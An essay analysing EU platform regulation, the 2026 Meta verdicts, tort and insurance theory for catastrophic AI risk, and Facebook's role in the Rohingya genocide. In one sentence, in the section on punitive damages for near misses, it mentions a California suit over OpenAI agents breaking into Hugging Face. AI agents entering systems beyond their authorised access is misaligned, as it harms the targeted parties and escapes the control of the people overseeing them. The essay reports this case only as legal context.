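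The Act also gives the Commission two faster powers. During proceedings, it can order temporary measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users and the evidence already suggests a breach. In a crisis that seriously threatens public security or public health, the Commission can require platforms to assess how they contribute to the threat and take measures against it, but only if the board of national regulators recommends this first. Each company chooses its specific measures, and the requirements last up to three months, with a possible extension.

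TikTok's experience in 2024 suggests that the first of these powers can work quickly. That spring, the company launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not carried out the required assessment beforehand and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days, and in August the Commission made its promise not to bring them back legally binding. The two-year delays are therefore not inevitable. But TikTok could switch the rewards off, whereas a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

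### The companies' objections

Temu called its fine disproportionate. It told Jahangir that the decision concerned its 2024 assessment, its first under the Act, and did not reflect its current systems. The fine was small compared with the legal maximum. Gulf News' *Commission says Temu neglected systemic risks from illegal products in EU* put Temu's revenue at $61.7 billion, which would allow a fine of up to about $3.7 billion. The Next Web's *Brussels fines Temu €200M under the DSA for unsafe baby toys* put the actual fine at about 0.4% of group revenue. The fine works out to roughly €1.50 for each of the 130 million EU users that DW reports for the site. A Commission official called the fine proportionate because the case covered one year's assessment and the conclusions were "clear-cut".

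Temu's other point, that the decision described an old version of its systems, is harder to judge. On 17 November 2026 the Commission issued a separate preliminary finding that Temu's countermeasures were also inadequate. It alleged that Temu asks sellers for safety test reports on only a very small share of products and often does not check the reports it receives. It also found that when Temu closes a store, the trader can keep selling through others (Rijo, 2026, *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%*). If the Commission confirms these findings, Temu's claim that the decision was out of date will look weaker. Rijo notes, however, that the Commission again published no figures. An AI developer could argue more forcefully that a decision was out of date, because it might have replaced the model several times by then.

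The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) argues more broadly that the duties are vague and amount to self-incrimination, since a company has to explain why its service is dangerous and then wait for the Commission to decide whether it has done enough. The firm accepts that the vagueness lets the Commission adapt the rules to new risks. But companies have an incentive to write bland assessments, which may escape notice, because a frank one gives the regulator evidence to use against them. Mystery shopping makes a bland assessment riskier for a marketplace, because the regulator may discover what the company left out. An AI developer assessing the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened has less reason to worry that anyone will prove its estimate too low.

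The Act requires companies to act before harm occurs, though some of these complaints treat it as a way of punishing past failures. Companies must look for foreseeable harms as well as existing ones, and they must assess critical new features before launch. The Commission did not have to show that a Temu charger had injured anyone, because the inadequate assessment was itself the breach. This is an advantage for catastrophic risk, because a regulator could fine a developer for a careless assessment while there was still time to improve it. The developer could also afford the fine, whereas it might not be able to pay the damages after a disaster.

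Yet a company does not need the Commission's approval to launch a feature. It carries out the assessment itself and can go ahead if it is satisfied with the result. The Commission usually finds out later, through an audit, a complaint or an investigation, whether the assessment was any good, so it mostly enforces the Act's pre-launch duties after launch.

The Commission's method for setting fines also suits harms that are already happening. It measured the gravity of Temu's breach partly by the number of EU users affected. A developer that badly underestimated a catastrophic risk might have affected nobody yet. The Commission could still treat the nature of the breach as grave, but it would have to justify a large fine with an estimate of what might happen. The developer would probably dispute that estimate in court.

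## The 2026 youth-harm verdicts and what damages can deter

The European Commission examines how well a company has assessed its risks, whereas juries in New Mexico and California had to decide whether Meta had misled or injured people and how much it should pay. They returned their verdicts a day apart in March 2026, and much larger sums followed later that year.

### The two March verdicts

On 24 March a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer-protection law. Lee (2026) reported in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* that the jurors agreed Meta had made false or misleading statements and had used "unconscionable" trade practices that took unfair advantage of children's inexperience. State investigators had set up accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual solicitations they received. Jurors also saw Meta's internal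 correspondence and heard from former employees.

The jury based its penalty on a count of children. The judge asked how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platform because they did not know the risks, or would have stayed away if they had known. The jurors settled on 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The state had asked for at least $2 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children* (2026). Ortutay and Huamani's *Yes, Mark Zuckerberg’s social media products are harmful for children* (2026) compares the penalty with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. At that rate, Meta takes in $375 million in about 16 hours.

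The Los Angeles case concerned a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. She blamed the apps for her depression and her distorted view of her body. The companies pointed out that her medical records described abuse at home and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the jurors had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems and whether defective design had directly caused her distress. They did not have to find that the apps had created her problems. On 25 March they found against both companies and awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and discourage others. Meta's 70% share is $4.2 million, or about 11 minutes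 of its revenue.

Meta said it would appeal the New Mexico verdict. Google said it would appeal in Los Angeles, while Meta said it was weighing its options there. Higher courts could still reduce or overturn both awards.

### The public nuisance ruling

The second phase of the New Mexico trial, held in May without a jury, addressed whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. Polluting a river is the classic example. Meta's lawyers compared the company to a factory to limit what the judge could order. They argued that a court may make a polluting factory stop its emissions and clean up, but should not close it or make its owner pay for illnesses that the smoke did not cause.

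Judge Bryan Biedscheid accepted the comparison and ruled against Meta on 6 August. He treated the platforms as the factory, the content and advertising as its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a five-year fund, with $420 million for treatment and most of the rest for screening and prevention. The state had asked for $953 million, according to *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta* (Koch, 2026). Biedscheid rejected the 15-year plan behind that request because it would have meant treating harms that do not exist yet. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares the fund to paying for an environmental clean-up, and the jury's $375 million to a punishment for past misconduct.

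Biedscheid also ordered changes to the platforms, including a 90-hour monthly limit for users under 18, warnings, and restrictions on AI chatbots. He allowed autoplay and infinite scroll because Meta's competitors use them too. The changes apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

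An order of this kind can prevent future harm, but New Mexico's courts will restrain an activity in advance only if it is "highly probable" that a nuisance will follow. If the danger is "uncertain or contingent", they may leave the victim to seek damages after the harm occurs. Meta's conduct met the test easily because the harm was already under way. A 1% yearly risk that an AI developer will cause a catastrophe would probably not meet it, so the remedy would be damages afterward.

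Some judges would relax the test for severe harms. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a toxic-waste site before it had poisoned anyone. The majority thought serious injury was highly probable, but Justice Howard Ryan wrote separately that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is severe. A court that followed Ryan could restrain a dangerous AI project earlier, if someone could prove even that lower probability.

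### The settlement and the October penalty

A larger case went to trial in Oakland, California, in August. Four states accused Meta of designing addictive features and collecting young children's data without their parents' consent. Meta settled in the second week, before Mark Zuckerberg could testify. In *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, Ortutay (2026) reported that the deal covers claims by 47 states. It includes payments of up to $17 billion over ten years, daily time limits, an overnight block that only a parent can lift, and an independent auditor, according to the California Attorney General. A court still has to approve it. The security news site CyberInsider puts the minimum payment at $12.1 billion and says the time limits could become stricter if competing platforms adopt similar ones. That clause addresses the problem that had stopped Biedscheid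 from ordering changes to autoplay. Individuals and school districts can continue their own lawsuits (Ortutay and Chan, 2026).

The biggest penalty came in a separate New Mexico case about privacy. In September a jury found that Facebook had broken the state's consumer law more than 43 million times in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. At $5,000 each, the violations came to about $220 billion, which a judge cut to $25 billion on 21 October (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*). Meta told ABC News that it would appeal (*Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026).

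| Case | Date in 2026 | Meta's payment | Share of 2025 revenue | Time to earn that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico jury penalty | 24 March | $375 million | 0.19% | 16 hours |
| Los Angeles verdict | 25 March | $4.2 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| New Mexico nuisance fund | 6 August | $567 million | 0.28% | 1 day |
| Settlement with 47 states | 26 August | $12.1 to $17.1 billion, over ten years | 6.0% to 8.5% | 22 to 31 days |
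| New Mexico privacy penalty | 21 October | $25 billion | 12.4% | 45 days |

A company's revenue is only a rough guide to whether a penalty will deter it. A penalty discourages conduct if the company expects to lose more from the penalty than it earns from the conduct, and nobody outside Meta knows how much it earned from the features at issue. New Mexico is also small, with about 0.6% of the US population. If every state had won as much per resident as the March jury awarded, the total would have been about $60 billion, roughly Meta's entire profit for 2025 (Ortutay and Yu, 2026). The states settled for $17 billion, less than a third of that, and ten years of supervision, which is still enough to get other platforms' attention.

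### Why these harms suit lawsuits

Most of the people harmed by social media were alive and could describe what had happened to them. Kaley testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many "likes" her posts had received. Teachers, doctors and police officers told the New Mexico court how the harm reached schools, hospitals and investigators.

Meta had also studied its own products and kept the results. A 2018 internal report described autoplay and endless scroll as "addictive-like". A June 2019 document on inappropriate contact with children found that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. The Los Angeles jury saw a memo on how much more often 11-year-olds returned to Instagram than to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. Both sets of lawyers used such documents to argue that Meta had known about the risks.

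The large number of similar cases made the cause easier to establish. One teenager's depression could have many causes, but researchers can compare thousands of teenagers with different levels of social media use. An expert for New Mexico, Zachary Ward, estimated that 21% of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had one without social media. Meta's experts replied that the studies do not definitively establish causation. Biedscheid found their analysis too restrictive and preferred to weigh the evidence as a whole. He also ruled that Meta remained responsible for its contribution even though TikTok, Snapchat and others had contributed.

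The large number of plaintiffs also gives lawyers a reason to invest in a difficult case. Kaley's case was a bellwether, a test case meant to show both sides how juries respond, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. The plaintiffs' histories differ, so the outcomes will too, but a $6 million award in every case would total $12 billion, and that possibility gives the companies a strong reason to settle. Meta can also afford to pay. But a US lawsuit by Rohingya refugees over Facebook's role in Myanmar failed even though it had living victims and a rich defendant.

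The verdicts took a long time to arrive. Kaley won 14 years after she first used YouTube and nine years after she joined Instagram. New Mexico sued in December 2023, more than five years after Meta's staff had first identified the addictive features, and the verdict took another 27 months. Someone who was 13 in 2018 was about 21 by the time of the verdict. The money may pay for treatment, but it cannot undo what happened during adolescence. Younger children can still be protected, so the time limits and age checks may matter more than the payments.

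### When liability works worse than regulation

Shavell's four considerations, which appeared as a journal article in 1984, help explain both why these lawsuits got so far and why an AI catastrophe would be harder. A company deciding whether to take a precaution compares its cost with the damages it expects to avoid. Those expected damages are:

p × q × (H or A, whichever is smaller)

Here p is the chance of causing the harm, q is the chance that a victim then sues and wins, H is the size of the harm and A is the most the company can pay. Society's expected loss is p × H. The company's expected damages equal that loss only if every victim sues and wins (q = 1) and the company can pay in full (A is at least H).

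The chance of escaping suit lowers q. Shavell notes that an injurer may never face a claim because the harm is spread too thinly for any victim to find suing worthwhile, because it takes years to appear, or because nobody can prove who caused it. All three protected platforms for years, as did Section 230, a US law that generally shields them from liability for what their users post. The 2026 plaintiffs got around Section 230 by suing over the apps' design. An AI developer might also escape liability. If a terrorist used an open-weight model to design a pathogen, investigators might never learn which model it was, and the developer could argue that the terrorist alone was to blame.

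Punitive damages can make up for a low q, the chance of being held liable. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell show that total damages should equal the harm divided by q. If one victim in ten wins, each winner should receive ten times the harm. Kaley's jury awarded a total of twice her compensatory damages, which by this rule would be right if half of all similar victims sued and won. The actual share is probably much smaller.

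Companies' knowledge of their own products is usually a reason to rely on liability. Meta, for example, had data on its teenage users that no government had. But much of what determines the risk of an AI catastrophe is outside the developer's company. Intelligence agencies may know more than the developer about who is trying to build a biological weapon, and security agencies may know more about which power stations an attacker could shut down. A developer cannot weigh those dangers properly if nobody tells it about them.

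Administrative cost is the weakest argument for relying on liability here. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so inspecting all of them would cost very little compared with the harm at stake. Lawsuits also have substantial administrative costs. The New Mexico case alone required a seven-week jury trial and three more weeks before a judge.

### Inability to pay

Even a company as rich as Meta is judgment-proof if the harm it could cause exceeds its assets. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 trillion loss, and could halve that risk with a precaution costing $15 billion a year.

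Suppose a company with $1 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion in harm, and could halve that chance by spending $15 billion a year on a precaution. Society's expected loss would fall from $50 billion a year to $25 billion, so the precaution would be worth $10 billion a year more than it costs. But the company can't pay more than the $1 trillion it has, so its expected payment would fall only from $10 billion a year to $5 billion. If it cares only about money, it will refuse to spend the $15 billion.

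Damages still have some effect. The same company would pay for any precaution that halved the risk for less than $5 billion, and it would pay for the $15 billion precaution if the company were worth more than $3 trillion. Damages deter too little when the possible harm is several times the company's value and the remaining precautions are expensive. Punitive damages would not help, because the first $1 trillion of ordinary damages would already have taken everything the company had.

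If the catastrophe left no court or claimant, the company would expect to pay nothing, so the threat of damages would not lead it to spend anything on prevention. Its managers would still have reason to be careful, since they would die too. But a manager who accepts a small risk of dying in exchange for great wealth or a place in history also imposes that risk on billions of people who would get neither.

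### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that courts should make companies pay before a catastrophe happens. They would award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that shows its developer risked far worse. The award would cover the share of the catastrophic risk for which no court could collect damages afterward. Most American states allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

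In the example above, the uncollectable part of the loss is $4 trillion, and 1% of that is $40 billion a year. Suppose the company also has a 10% chance each year of a near miss that does $100 million of damage. A punitive award of $400 billion for each near miss would add $40 billion a year to the company's expected costs. If the precaution also halves the chance of near misses, it saves the company $20 billion in punitive damages and $5 billion in ordinary damages. The total equals the $25 billion benefit to society, so the company will buy the precaution.

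The proposal works in theory because the company can afford a $400 billion award. If near misses were only as common as catastrophes, at 1% a year, the award would have to be $4 trillion, and the company would be judgment-proof again. In this example, it can pay only if near misses are at least four times as common as catastrophes. The company would also have less to lose after paying one award.

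Deterrence also depends on whether the same precautions prevent both near misses and catastrophes. A developer could reduce its near misses by fixing the minor faults that lead to lawsuits while leaving rarer, more serious faults unfixed. It could also hide small incidents, and a $400 billion penalty would give it a strong reason to do so.

The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court threw out a $145 million punitive award in a case with $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. The award in the example is 4,000 times the compensation. Supporters of such an award can cite *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But in *Philip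 Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a company for injuries to people outside the case, and nearly everyone at risk from a catastrophe would be outside the case. Legislatures could help by writing the penalty into a statute, as New Mexico did with its penalty of $5,000 per violation.

Even then, someone has to estimate the risk. If one expert puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.01%, the right award is $400 billion by the first estimate and $4 billion by the second. A jury can learn something from a near miss about how the system fails, but one incident cannot settle a hundredfold disagreement. Weil's proposal is therefore most useful where small failures are fairly common and closely resemble large ones. California's suit against OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face may show how American courts treat a case of that kind.

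### Compulsory insurance

A law could instead require a developer to insure itself against the whole $5 trillion loss. A fair premium would be $50 billion a year without the precaution and $25 billion with it. The company would save $25 billion in premiums by spending $15 billion on the precaution, so it would take the precaution even if it never expected to pay damages itself. The insurer, a private company with its own money at stake, would have to check that the precaution was real.

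Nobody could sell that policy today. The broker Aon put the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, at $715 billion at the end of 2024. If they committed all of it to insuring this one company, they and the company could together pay about $1.7 trillion. The precaution would then save them about $8.6 billion a year, still less than it costs. Like the developer, an insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has reason to ignore losses it could never pay.

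Insurers also need to know what to charge. They can price car insurance because they have seen millions of accidents, and they stay solvent because those accidents are spread over time. AI catastrophes have no such record, and a single one could produce claims on thousands of policies at once. Compulsory insurance is more promising for moderate harms, such as a cyberattack that costs $2 billion, where insurers could both pay the claims and learn from earlier ones.

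A government could insure the rest and charge developers a premium. It could pay more than any private insurer, and premiums that fell as safety improved would encourage precautions. But to set those premiums, the government would have to judge how dangerous each company's models were and how much each safeguard helped. That is most of a safety regulator's work, so the government might as well require the most important safeguards directly.

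### The nuclear liability pool

The United States has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers would not cover the full cost of a serious accident, and utilities would not build reactors without protection from ruinous claims. The Act made compensation more certain but limited what the industry would have to pay.

Compensation comes in two layers. The operator of each large plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's reactors share the excess, paying up to about $158 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers provide around $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, although Congress has promised to consider what further compensation is needed. Congress extended the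 Act in 2024 until the end of 2065.

The scheme has handled a small accident but never a large one. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. The pool would cover less than a tenth of the cost of an American accident on that scale.

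Pooling gives nuclear operators a reason to watch one another, since each may have to pay for another's mistake. After the Three Mile Island accident, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects member plants. AI developers in a similar pool might press a careless member to improve. With only a few members, though, each would have to commit an enormous sum and open its systems to its closest competitors. A US pool also could not easily include the Chinese companies that release many of the best open-weight models.

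The cap weakens deterrence. If the AI company in the example could lose no more than $16 billion, halving its risk would save it only $80 million a year, compared with $5 billion under ordinary liability. Nuclear operators still take expensive precautions because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires them. A company needs the commission's licence to build and run a reactor, and the commission's inspectors work at every plant. Licensing is the main safeguard against accidents, and the pool compensates victims if an accident happens anyway.

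Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) shows in theory that a similar combination is often best, with a minimum standard for everyone and liability to encourage companies with unusually high risks to do more. An AI law that copied Price-Anderson's liability cap without the licensing would give developers less reason to be careful than they have now.

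## Facebook in Myanmar: platform harm that could not be undone

Kaley heard the verdict in her case, and treatment may still help her, but the 2017 killings in Myanmar cannot be undone. Soldiers killed thousands of Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority in the west of the country, after hatred of them had spread on Facebook for years. People still dispute how much Facebook contributed.

### The warnings and the killings

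Facebook reached Myanmar in 2011, when very few people there were online. Internet use grew quickly after foreign phone companies entered the market in 2014 and the price of a SIM card fell from hundreds of dollars to less than two. According to allegations summarized in the Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), Facebook (now Meta) had arranged for phones sold in the country to come with its app already installed. By 2018, about 18 million of Myanmar's roughly 53 million people used the site, and many used little else online.

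In 2012, violence in Rakhine State, where most Rohingya lived, killed almost 200 people and drove about 140,000 from their homes. Every year from 2013 to 2017, activists and researchers warned Facebook that posts on its site could lead to more violence. Steve Stecklow of Reuters described several of these warnings in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). In November 2013 Aela Callan, a journalist on a fellowship at Stanford, discussed hate speech and fake pages with a Facebook vice president. The researcher Matt Schissler raised the problem with other staff in March 2014. That July, a false rape accusation spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. In May 2015 the entrepreneur David Madden told employees at the company's headquarters that Facebook could play the part in Myanmar that radio had played in Rwanda's genocide.

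On 25 August 2017 an armed Rohingya group attacked police and army posts, and the military responded with what it called clearance operations. Soldiers shot civilians, raped women and girls, and burned villages. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh, according to UN News (2026).

In early September, chain messages on Facebook Messenger warned Buddhists of a coming Muslim attack and Muslims of a Buddhist one. Local groups reported the messages to Facebook. Six of these groups later wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the messages had been circulating for more than three days before the groups reported them, and that Facebook had relied on volunteers to notice them.

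On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. It rejected Myanmar's defence that the campaign was a legitimate operation against insurgents, as CBS News' *Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya, U.N. top court rules* (2026) reported. The court accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths and found that the destruction had affected about 392 villages, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026). The six dissenting judges did not doubt that the military had committed serious abuses, but they thought it might have meant to expel the Rohingya or punish them collectively rather than destroy them. Myanmar's government called the ruling "unfair" (ABC News, *Myanmar dismisses the UN court's ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide*, 2026).

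### What the UN and Amnesty concluded

In 2018, a UN fact-finding mission reported on the violence after interviewing 875 people. It called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate and described the company's response as "slow and ineffective". Its evidence included a post that attacked a human rights defender for supposedly cooperating with the mission. The mission reported the post to Facebook four times, and each time Facebook replied that it broke none of its rules.

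The mission did not determine how far Facebook posts had led to violence. It called for an independent examination of the question, and regretted that Facebook could not supply figures on hate speech in Myanmar.

In 2022, Amnesty International's *The social atrocity* went further, concluding that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted incitement and that Meta had "substantially contributed" to the harm. Amnesty had access to internal company documents that former employee Frances Haugen had disclosed in 2021. In one, from 2019, employees wrote that recommendations and the pursuit of engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on Facebook.

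The mission mainly blamed Facebook for failing to stop other people's incitement, while Amnesty also blamed it for spreading that incitement. Under the UN's guidelines for business, a company should help to remedy an abuse it contributed to, but does not have the same duty if its services were merely linked to the abuse. Amnesty's conclusion therefore supported the refugees' demand for compensation. However, many of the internal documents describe Facebook's systems in general, or their effects in other countries and years. They make it likely that Facebook amplified incitement in Myanmar, but don't show by how much.

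### How engagement ranking can amplify incitement

Facebook chose which posts to show people partly by engagement, meaning how many likes, comments and shares each post attracted. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, illustrated the refugees' claim with two imaginary posts, a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and a false story about a Rohingya plot against Buddhists. Angry readers comment on the false story and share it, so Facebook shows it to more people, even if nobody at the company prefers it. Some of those people also react, and the author learns from the response to write more posts like it.

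A small difference in engagement can produce a large difference in reach. Suppose 1,000 people see each post at first. Every 100 people who see the recipe lead Facebook to show it to another 90, and every 100 who see the false story lead it to show that to another 110. After 30 rounds, about 9,600 people have seen the recipe and 182,000 have seen the false story. A moderator who removes the false story after ten rounds limits its audience to about 18,500.

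Users' objections to a hateful post could cause Facebook's ranking system to promote it. In 2014 Facebook supported a Burmese campaign against hate speech by creating stickers that users could post in reply to hateful content. According to Amnesty International's *Facebook's systems promoted violence against Rohingya; Meta owes reparations*, the algorithms treated the stickers as a sign that people were enjoying a post and showed the post to more people.

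Facebook's moderation was too limited to catch much of this. In early 2015, only two people reviewing posts spoke Burmese, according to Stecklow. The refugees alleged that people could post in Burmese but could report posts only through an English-language form. Software helped little, partly because many phones in Myanmar encoded Burmese text in a non-standard way. Stecklow found that Facebook's translation tool turned a post calling for the killing of all Muslims in Myanmar into a remark about rainbows.

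### What Facebook admitted

In August 2018, a year after the killings began, Facebook removed the accounts of the army chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and other military figures. The pages and accounts it removed had almost 12 million followers. The Diplomat (2021) reported that more removals followed over the next few months. Facebook admitted that it had been too slow to act, and a US judge, Zia Faruqui, later cited this admission against it, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Judge*. In November 2018 the company published a report it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR, and agreed that it had not done enough to stop people from using the site to incite violence.

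These admissions were about moderation, and Facebook did not accept that it had caused the killings. It has also refused refugees' requests for reparations, according to Arab News' *Rohingya seek reparations from Facebook for role in massacre*.

### The lawsuit and Section 230

In December 2021 a Rohingya refugee in the United States sued Meta on behalf of a wider group, seeking at least $150 billion. That is about nine months of Meta's 2025 revenue, so the obstacles to compensation were legal rather than financial.

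The trial judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had missed a two-year time limit (MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*). Even if the two years had started with Facebook's admission in November 2018, they would have ended 13 months before the plaintiffs sued. Such a deadline protects defendants from stale claims, but it is hard on people who have fled to refugee camps and may learn only years later how a company's software works.

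On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Section 230, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The court applies it in three steps, and everyone agreed on the first, that Facebook is an online service.

At the second step, the court decides whether the claim treats the company as a publisher. The refugees said it did not, because they were complaining about defective design: the likes and comments that rewarded extreme posts, the algorithm that promoted them, and the lack of a way to report them in Burmese. The judges replied that under the court's earlier decisions, recommending other people's posts counts as publishing. They contrasted the case with *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the families of teenagers killed in a car crash sued over a Snapchat feature that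 displayed a user's speed. That feature could encourage reckless driving regardless of what anyone posted, whereas the refugees' injuries depended on what the posts said.

This contrast also helps explain why the youth-harm plaintiffs got further. They could argue that autoplay and endless scrolling encourage compulsive use whatever the videos contain. That argument doesn't work for incitement, which is dangerous because of its content, so Section 230 gives platforms more protection when their algorithms help spread calls for violence than when their design encourages compulsive use by teenagers.

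The third step is to decide whether the company helped create what made the content unlawful. The judges said Facebook had not, because it gave users an empty box to write in and its algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts the same as any others.

All three judges thought their court had read Section 230 too broadly. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would have ruled that Section 230 did not bar the claims, and urged a larger panel to reconsider the court's earlier decisions. She argued that an algorithm's recommendation is the platform's own message. Another appeals court had taken that view in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), after a ten-year-old girl died attempting a challenge that TikTok had recommended to her. Judge Ryan Nelson preferred to wait for a case about a modern, personalized algorithm before reconsidering those decisions. He also doubted that Facebook is a "product"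 under product-liability law, so the refugees might lose even without Section 230. They would also have to overcome the time limit.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who often defends Section 230, says in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* that the facts sound like a straightforward case for immunity, despite the tragedy. Supporters also value the law because it lets a website end a lawsuit early. The Ninth Circuit weakened that protection in August 2026, when it ruled that a platform that loses a Section 230 argument cannot appeal immediately. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that small services as well as large ones will now have to pay for long cases. The objection is serious, since a small forum may remove lawful posts rather than risk a trial.

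In May 2026, the refugees asked for a rehearing by 11 judges. Meta opposed the request in June, arguing that the court did not need to revisit its reading of the law (Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). There is no public report of a decision on the request. On 3 November, another Ninth Circuit panel still cited the April ruling and again held that Section 230 protects recommendations (*Doe v. Facebook, Inc*, 2026).

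But the November panel allowed one claim to continue, from a sex-trafficking victim who argued that Instagram lacked an adequate way to report trafficking. The judges held that Section 230 does not bar this claim, because Meta could improve its reporting tools without monitoring posts. The refugees had also complained about reporting, but their lawyers mentioned it only once in their opening brief and did not defend it in their reply, so the court treated the argument as abandoned. It therefore never fully considered one of the simplest precautions Facebook could have taken in Myanmar, a reporting form in Burmese.

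Courts outside the United States are not bound by Section 230. In April 2025 a Kenyan court agreed to hear a case about Facebook's algorithms and the conflict in Ethiopia, according to Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025). The court ruled only that it had jurisdiction, so the claimants still have to prove their claims.

### How much of the harm was Facebook's?

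Meta argued that the refugees had shown no causal link between its conduct and the military's actions. This argument has some merit. Soldiers carried out most of the killing under orders that their commanders could have given without Facebook. The military also had other ways to spread propaganda, and the violence of 2012 came before most people in Myanmar were online.

The International Court of Justice's ruling in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) supports part of the case against Facebook, though Meta was not a party. The ruling includes a section on a "Facebook military network". In a passage quoted by the journalist Björn Staschen (2026), the judges found that the military had "broadly spread hatred of the Rohingya" through this network. The court treated hate speech as one of several factors that helped reveal the military's intent. But the military's posts could be evidence of intent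 without having caused anyone to kill.

LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) reports that the court also held that decades of discrimination and hate speech, which covers much more than Facebook, had contributed to the genocide. The judges rejected, by 14 votes to one, the claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private individuals to commit genocide. Johnson (2026) reported in *Myanmar's Rohingya People Called 'Muslim Dogs' Before Attacks, ICJ Hears* that The Gambia's lawyers had cited a Facebook video in January. In the video, from August 2017, a soldier urged people to bring swords.

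Facebook probably had more influence on civilians than on soldiers under orders. The court found that Myanmar had done nothing to restrain civilians who joined the attacks. Years of hateful posts may have made some of those civilians more willing to take part and the wider public more accepting of the campaign.

Research on Rwanda suggests how someone might measure this. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive a radio station calling for violence with villages where hills blocked the signal. He attributed about a tenth of participation in the genocide to the broadcasts. A similar study of Myanmar would need data on which posts people in each area saw and when, and Facebook holds most of that data. The Gambia asked a US court for the deleted posts, and in September 2021 Faruqui ordered Facebook to release them. He warned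 that withholding them would waste a chance to "understand how disinformation begat genocide", according to Frontier Myanmar's *Facebook ordered to release anti-Rohingya posts for genocide case*. Another judge reversed that part of the order in December on privacy grounds.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that Facebook helped spread hatred and ignored repeated warnings, but it is not enough to attribute any particular percentage of the deaths to the company. Even a small share would be serious. If Facebook's conduct raised the death toll by 1%, that would be about 100 people, twice the threshold in California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

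Some platform harms therefore cannot be undone. Each like, share and recommendation had little effect by itself, but together they contributed to an atrocity. The ICJ ordered Myanmar to let displaced Rohingya return safely and to return or replace their property, but that cannot help the people who died. A regulator who looks only at individual posts, or only at average effects on users, could miss this kind of harm until it is too late to prevent it.

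### What might have helped beforehand

The most obvious missing precaution was Burmese-speaking moderators. Facebook had 99 of them by November 2018. Assuming each cost $30,000 a year, a team that size would have cost about $3 million in 2014, roughly what Facebook earned in two hours. Facebook reported that in the third quarter of 2018 it found 63% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before anyone reported it, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. Those figures leave out hate speech that Facebook never found, but they show that it could improve quickly once it tried.

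Moderators could have removed calls for violence before they spread widely, and a reporting form in Burmese would have helped them find those posts. They would have had more trouble with private messages and with military pages that pretended to be about celebrities or entertainment. Finding those pages required investigators who could trace who ran them. None of these measures would have stopped a general from ordering an attack, though they might have reduced the audience for the military's posts.

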